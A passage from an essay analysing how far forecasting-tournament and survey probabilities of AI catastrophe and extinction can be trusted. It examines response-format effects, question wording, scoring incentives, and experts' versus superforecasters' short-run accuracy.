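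These multiples leave out the future lives that would be lost in a survivable catastrophe, which would also prevent births and could leave humanity more vulnerable to extinction later. A near-extinction with 6,000 survivors might put almost as many future people at risk as extinction itself. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity might have little effect on how many people live in the year 3000.

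## How far the elicited probabilities can be trusted

Nobody can check the tournament's forecasts for 2100 for another 74 years, but we can work out which errors they are likely to contain and how those errors would affect the results. Some would badly distort expected deaths without affecting q, the chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction, while others would make q far too high or too low but hardly change the probability of catastrophe.

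### Errors that cancel and errors that distort

Suppose a forecaster really believes there is a 5% chance of AI catastrophe and a 0.05% chance of AI extinction, a ratio of 100. The table shows the effects of various errors in reporting these probabilities, assuming that catastrophes with survivors kill 10% of humanity.

| Error | Reported catastrophe | Reported extinction | Ratio | Expected deaths | Extinction's share |
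|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.05% | 100 | 45 million | 9% |
| Doubles both | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 89 million | 9% |
| Adds one percentage point to both | 6% | 1.05% | 5.7 | 127 million | 68% |
| Multiplies only extinction by ten | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 78 million | 53% |
| Rounds both to whole percentages | 5% | 0% | None | 41 million | 0% |

Doubling both answers doubles expected deaths but leaves the ratio and extinction's share unchanged. Adding one percentage point to both answers reduces the ratio from 100 to 5.7. This could happen if she finds it hard to express very small numbers and puts every unlikely event at around 1%. The gap between her answers is still 4.95 points, so her implied probability of a catastrophe with survivors is correct. The whole error is in her probability of extinction, where each percentage point adds 82 million expected deaths.

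An error of this kind would change the ratio of catastrophe to extinction much more for the tournament's superforecasters than for its AI experts, even though superforecasters are probably better at handling small probabilities. If the superforecasters' medians for 2100 were both 0.3 percentage points too high, the true values would be 1.83% for catastrophe and 0.08% for extinction, and the ratio would be 23 instead of 5.6. If catastrophes with survivors kill 30% of humanity on average, extinction's share of expected deaths would fall from 42% to 13%. Lowering the AI experts' medians by the same amount would change their ratio only from 4 to 4.3 and extinction's share from 53% to 50%.

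### The "1-in-X" experiment

The best evidence that people struggle with small probabilities comes from a survey that accompanied the tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, the latter close to the AI experts' 3%.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers first gave ten example probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents then filled in X to give a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster. The median for AI extinction was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than the 2% from the percentage answers. Taken literally, the percentage answers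 imply 164 million expected deaths from AI extinction, and the 1-in-X answers imply about 270.

The graduates' estimates of catastrophe also fell sharply. The ratio of catastrophe to extinction stayed the same if both sets of estimates fell by the same factor, but rose tenfold if the catastrophe estimates fell by a factor of only 60,000.

In the same data, the ratio of extinction risk from any cause to extinction risk from AI changed little. In percentages, extinction from any cause was 2.5 times as likely as extinction from AI. In the follow-up, the median for any cause was 1 in 15 million, twice the figure for AI. Both probabilities fell more than half a million-fold, yet AI's share of extinction risk only rose from 40% to 50%. The graduates seem to have had a fairly steady sense of how the two risks compared, even though they had almost no sense of what number to put on either. This doesn't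 show that the catastrophe-to-extinction ratio would be stable too, because the two extinctions may have felt equally remote, while a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity might not feel as remote.

The follow-up changed both the response format and the examples, so it can't show which caused the fall. There is some reason to suspect the format, because *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is written as "5%" than when it is written as "1 in 20". Someone who feels that extinction is very unlikely might therefore write 2% in one format, but find "1 in 50" alarmingly high in the other and give a much lower probability. People are also used to seeing percentages for events such as rain or election wins, and odds of one in a million for lottery tickets.

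The examples could have had an even larger effect than the format. After reading that a newborn has a 1-in-10-million chance of becoming president, a respondent who thinks AI extinction is less likely than that has to write a number above 10 million. A different list, with a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five and a 1-in-100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident, might have produced much higher probabilities in the same format. Separating the effects of format and examples would take four groups of respondents, so that each format appears both with and without the rare-event examples.

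Even a clean experiment would show only that answers depend on the method, not which answers are right. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends expected frequencies for probabilities below 1%, which favours something like the 1-in-X format. But it also warns against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators, and the follow-up's list of examples encouraged that comparison.

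There is also a general reason to distrust an answer as low as 1 in 30 million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates a tiny probability, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The chance that the argument is flawed may be far larger than the calculated probability. Suppose an argument puts AI extinction at 1 in 30 million, but has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the risk is 0.1%. The overall probability is then about

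(99% × 1 in 30 million) + (1% × 0.1%) = 1 in 100,000

This is 300 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Few people have an argument about AI in 2100 that deserves even 99% confidence.

A forecaster who allows for being wrong about AI can reasonably give a lower ratio of catastrophe to extinction than her main argument implies. Suppose that argument gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 0.001% chance of extinction, a ratio of 1,000. She also thinks there is a 5% chance that she has misunderstood AI, in which case the probabilities would be 5% and 1%. Averaging over both possibilities gives 1.2% and 0.051%, a ratio of about 24. Her answers would look like those of someone who can't express small probabilities, even though she has a good reason not to give a tiny probability of extinction. This doesn't show that the tournament's low ratios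 are right, because she still has to guess how likely catastrophe and extinction are if she has misunderstood AI.

### Whether experts have the same problem

The graduates' answers matter here only if specialists and superforecasters make similar mistakes. Both groups are probably less prone to them. Most of the tournament's experts had already thought about these risks and had some idea of their own probability. Superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities and should know that 2% and 1 in 50 are the same.

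The superforecasters also had no trouble writing very small percentages. In the tournament's raw data, their highest forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero one. Their median was 0.38%, so at least half of them forecast less than 1%. The 29 AI experts used a narrower range, from roughly one in a thousand to near certainty, apart from two outliers. They may find small numbers harder to express, or they may sincerely think the risk is at least 0.1%.

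Even if the experts were less affected than the public, their answers could still be far too high. If they were too high by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 33,000, and expected deaths from extinction would fall from 246 million to 246,000. The tournament's organisers also gave participants any earlier expert estimates as background material. An estimate such as Toby Ord's one in ten for AI could raise an unsure forecaster's answer.

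Medical specialists can be sensitive to the format too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which experts on cancer of the oesophagus estimated a large number of probabilities. They felt uncomfortable marking answers on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1, and when several answers went on the same line, they seemed to space the marks to look neat. Asking for frequencies didn't solve the problem, because the experts found it very hard to picture a hundred patients with a rare combination of characteristics. Lotteries, another standard method, required them to imagine strange or unethical situations.

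The AI forecasters had to imagine something much further from experience than a hundred cancer patients. They also gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100 in a row, and might have spaced them to look sensible. If so, the ratio between one forecaster's answers would partly reflect how far apart she thought they should be.

AI Impacts has considered whether AI researchers' typical 5% for extinction or disempowerment might really mean something like 0.0001%. Its methodology FAQ makes four points against this:

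- Someone with such a tiny probability in mind who felt obliged to use a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many researchers answered 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those were also confused attempts at tiny numbers.
- Only one study is known to have found the million-fold effect, and its lower answers may not be the more reliable ones.
- People who think more about AI should come across other rare events and lower their estimates, but researchers who had thought a lot about its social impact gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

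The point about whole numbers is weaker than it seems, because a researcher who feels only that extinction is "very unlikely" has no tiny probability in mind to round. If the other percentages in a questionnaire are 30% or 60%, 5% might express that feeling quite well. The point about people who have thought more is stronger, although people who are already worried could be more likely to take an interest in AI's social impact.

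AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% or 1% might be better written as tiny fractions of a percent, but notes that this is irrelevant to a median of 5%. It would, however, affect the ratio of the catastrophe probability to the extinction probability. If someone answers 5% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, replacing the 1% with 0.01% would raise the ratio from 5 to 500. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work. The size of the error in the tournament's figures will remain unknown until someone repeats the 1-in-X experiment with AI experts and superforecasters.

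### Small changes in wording

AI Impacts has also tested how much AI researchers' answers depend on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares three versions of the question, each put to a different random group in 2023.

| What the question asks about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
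| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the version about loss of control should get lower answers than the broader version. It got higher ones in both 2022 and 2023. In 2022, the means were 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for the broader version. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the 2023 means less than 1% of the time. Mentioning a particular route to disaster may have made disaster easier to imagine. Each researcher saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves.

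A broader question about the effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, produced lower answers. Respondents divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and gave a mean of 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They had to assume that this AI would exist, and the category could include outcomes other than extinction or disempowerment. Both differences should have raised the mean above 16.2%, but it was little more than half that. Respondents may have given fewer very high answers because their probabilities had to add up to 100%. The median was 5%, the same as in two of the three versions in the table, so comparing only medians would have hidden the difference.

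Answers about timing depend even more on how the question is asked. Researchers who were asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence by fixed dates put the 50% point 34 years away, while those asked for dates at fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Their combined forecast was 2047, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast was 2116. This matters for any extinction forecast with a deadline, because someone who expects such AI in 2047 has to consider many more years of danger before 2100 than someone who expects it in 2116.

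Surveys of the public also vary. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that US respondents gave a median of about 15% for AI extinction by 2100, compared with 2% among the tournament's graduates. But the most common answer was about 1%, and there is no way to tell whether a respondent reached that figure carefully or gave it because it seemed the lowest respectable answer.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median probability of 70%, after the Harvard event, that "unimpeded" AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. Given the word "unimpeded", respondents were supposed to ignore anything society might do to reduce the danger. Self-selection probably raised the figure too, so we can't tell how much the wording contributed.

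The answer options could also influence people's responses. If a questionnaire offered fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, a low answer would look normal and a high one extreme, even if the question was neutral.

The tournament asked the same people about catastrophe and extinction in similar words, which avoids some of these problems for q. If the wording makes AI disasters in general seem twice as likely, both answers double and q doesn't change. Wording that makes only extinction easier to imagine would still distort q.

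### People who are pessimistic about everything

The tournament participants who gave high probabilities to AI, nuclear and biological risks tended to give high probabilities to natural disasters too. Studying AI doesn't teach a person much about asteroids, so if someone gives unusually high probabilities to both, a general outlook or a habit of choosing large numbers is probably at least part of the explanation.

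This suggests a rough correction. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from natural causes by 2100 was 0.0043%. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.043% for natural extinction, 12% for AI catastrophe and 3% for AI extinction. Dividing all three by ten, to bring her natural risk into line with the median, would give 1.2% for AI catastrophe and 0.3% for AI extinction. Her expected deaths would fall by 90%, while q would stay at 25% because it is the ratio of her two AI probabilities.

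The correction may be too harsh. Someone who believes civilisation is fragile has good reason to expect more deaths from asteroids, pandemics and AI alike. She could be right, in which case her high forecasts would reflect one sound belief instead of a bias. Or she may have trouble expressing very small probabilities. Her estimate for asteroids would then be far too high, but her estimate for AI might be only slightly too high, so dividing both by ten would be a mistake.

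General pessimism also fails to cancel if it is stronger for the worst outcomes. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts implied an annual risk of death from new biological dangers 20 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts did, and an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high. The gap between the groups was therefore seven times as large for extinction as for deaths. For AI by 2100, the gap is only 1.4 times as large for extinction as for catastrophe, so a general difference in outlook would mostly cancel. By 2050 it is 5.4 times as large, so the groups' temperaments could affect q much more.

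### Rewards for forecasts about the end of the world

Ordinary scoring rules encourage honest forecasts because the forecaster will be alive to be scored, whatever the outcome. A common rule penalises her by the square of the gap between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If humanity survives, a forecast of 20% for extinction gets a penalty of 0.04, and a forecast of zero gets none. If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to be penalised. A forecaster who wants the smallest penalty should therefore answer zero, however likely she thinks extinction is.

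The same rule produces a smaller error for catastrophe. Suppose she believes there is a 3% chance of extinction, a 9% chance of a catastrophe with survivors and an 88% chance of neither, and expects someone to score her forecasts whenever anyone survives. There is then a 97% chance that she is scored, including a 9% chance that she is scored after a catastrophe. Her best answer for catastrophe is therefore 9 ÷ 97, or 9.3%, instead of her true 12%. Her best answer for extinction is still zero, so her reported q would be zero instead of 25%. An incentive to answer strategically would therefore affect q more than the probability of catastrophe.

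Probably few people calculate like this, and most surveys offer no reward for accuracy. A forecaster may care more about her reputation. Someone who campaigns for AI regulation could benefit from giving a high number, while someone whose colleagues think AI risk is silly might prefer a low one. Neither will have to explain an embarrassing score, because the event is so far away.

Karger and colleagues found that the tournament participants most concerned about AI risk made especially extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range. This is only weak evidence for their suggestion that participants were defending what they already believed, because we would see the same pattern if these participants sincerely expected AI to become dangerous only after several decades.

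Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other people's answers. This avoids the problem that nobody could be scored after extinction, but it can't remove an error that the whole group shares. If the group's median for extinction is 1.05% because most members avoid small numbers, a forecaster who knows that the right answer is 0.05% still gets the best score by predicting 1.05%. The scoring gives her no reason to correct the others, though the prizes for rationales might.

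Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's report on its expert panel originally presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to a correction noted in a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert actually thought that 23% of panellists would say the world most closely matched the rapid scenario. Someone who was certain that the rapid scenario would not happen could give the same answer if they expected 23% of the panel to say that it had.

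Researchers could instead score forecasters on earlier events that indicate whether the long-run danger is growing, but Karger and colleagues say such proxies are hard to find. For instance, a forecaster's record on AI test scores may be a poor guide to her judgement of how an AI catastrophe would end.

### What short-run accuracy shows

The tournament's short-run questions are the closest thing to a test of its participants' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public and were about as accurate as each other overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of tournament participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

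On AI, both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
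| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Together, the four outcomes favour the experts by perhaps 2 or 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that treats each group as a single forecaster and the outcomes as independent. All four outcomes depended on rapid improvement in large language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

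Even that figure doesn't show that experts are better forecasters in general, because they did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Specialists may expect their own field to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology.

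Giving the AI experts more weight would have little effect on q, because their larger probabilities already make up most of the equal average. If we treat each group's median as its belief and average the groups equally, the chance by 2100 is 7.1% for catastrophe and 1.7% for extinction, so q is 24%. Giving the experts three times as much weight raises the probabilities to 9.5% and 2.3%, and q to 25%. Expected deaths rise by more than a third.

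The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for a link between individual accuracy on the resolved questions and forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate short-run forecasters were not noticeably more worried or more sceptical than the rest. There is also little reason to be confident in individual skill, because the average participant failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

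The Forecasting Research Institute says that the algorithms did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change would also be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened. Any track record is seriously limited as evidence about catastrophe forecasts, because forecasters who give very different small probabilities get almost the same score when no catastrophe happens.

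A период without an AI catastrophe would do little to show which group's forecasts were better. The superforecasters gave a 99.27% probability that no AI catastrophe would happen by 2050, and the experts gave 95%. If 2050 arrives without one, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by 99.27 to 95, or 1.04 to 1. Even if 2100 arrives without one, it will favour them by only 1.11 to 1. Neither result would provide direct evidence about q, which concerns what happens after a catastrophe begins.

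Forecasts of AI progress will be easier to judge. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, that would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, though it would be stronger evidence about when AGI arrives than about how dangerous it is.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress since ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 that included a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published the results. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models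 had between them already solved three. The jump in overall ability was therefore smaller than the score suggests, but GPT-5.2 still reached 33% years earlier than the median expert predicted.

Correcting for this would raise the probabilities of both catastrophe and extinction, but its effect on their ratio is unclear. In 2022, assuming AGI by 2070 tripled the experts' median probability of extinction and roughly quadrupled the superforecasters'. In 2026, assuming rapid rather than slow progress raised a different panel's median probability of catastrophe fivefold. Together, these results seem to show that faster progress raises the probability of catastrophe more than that of extinction, which would lower q.

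The comparison is misleading because the baselines differ. The 2022 figures measure the change from forecasters' ordinary expectations to a world with AGI, while the 2026 figure measures the change from slow progress to rapid progress. Relative to their ordinary expectations, the 2026 experts only doubled their forecast of catastrophe under rapid progress, from 5% to 10%. If the forecast of extinction tripled, q would then be 1.5 times as high instead of lower. The change of panel and the different definitions of fast progress could easily explain a difference that large, so we can't tell from the available forecasts whether faster progress would raise or lower q.
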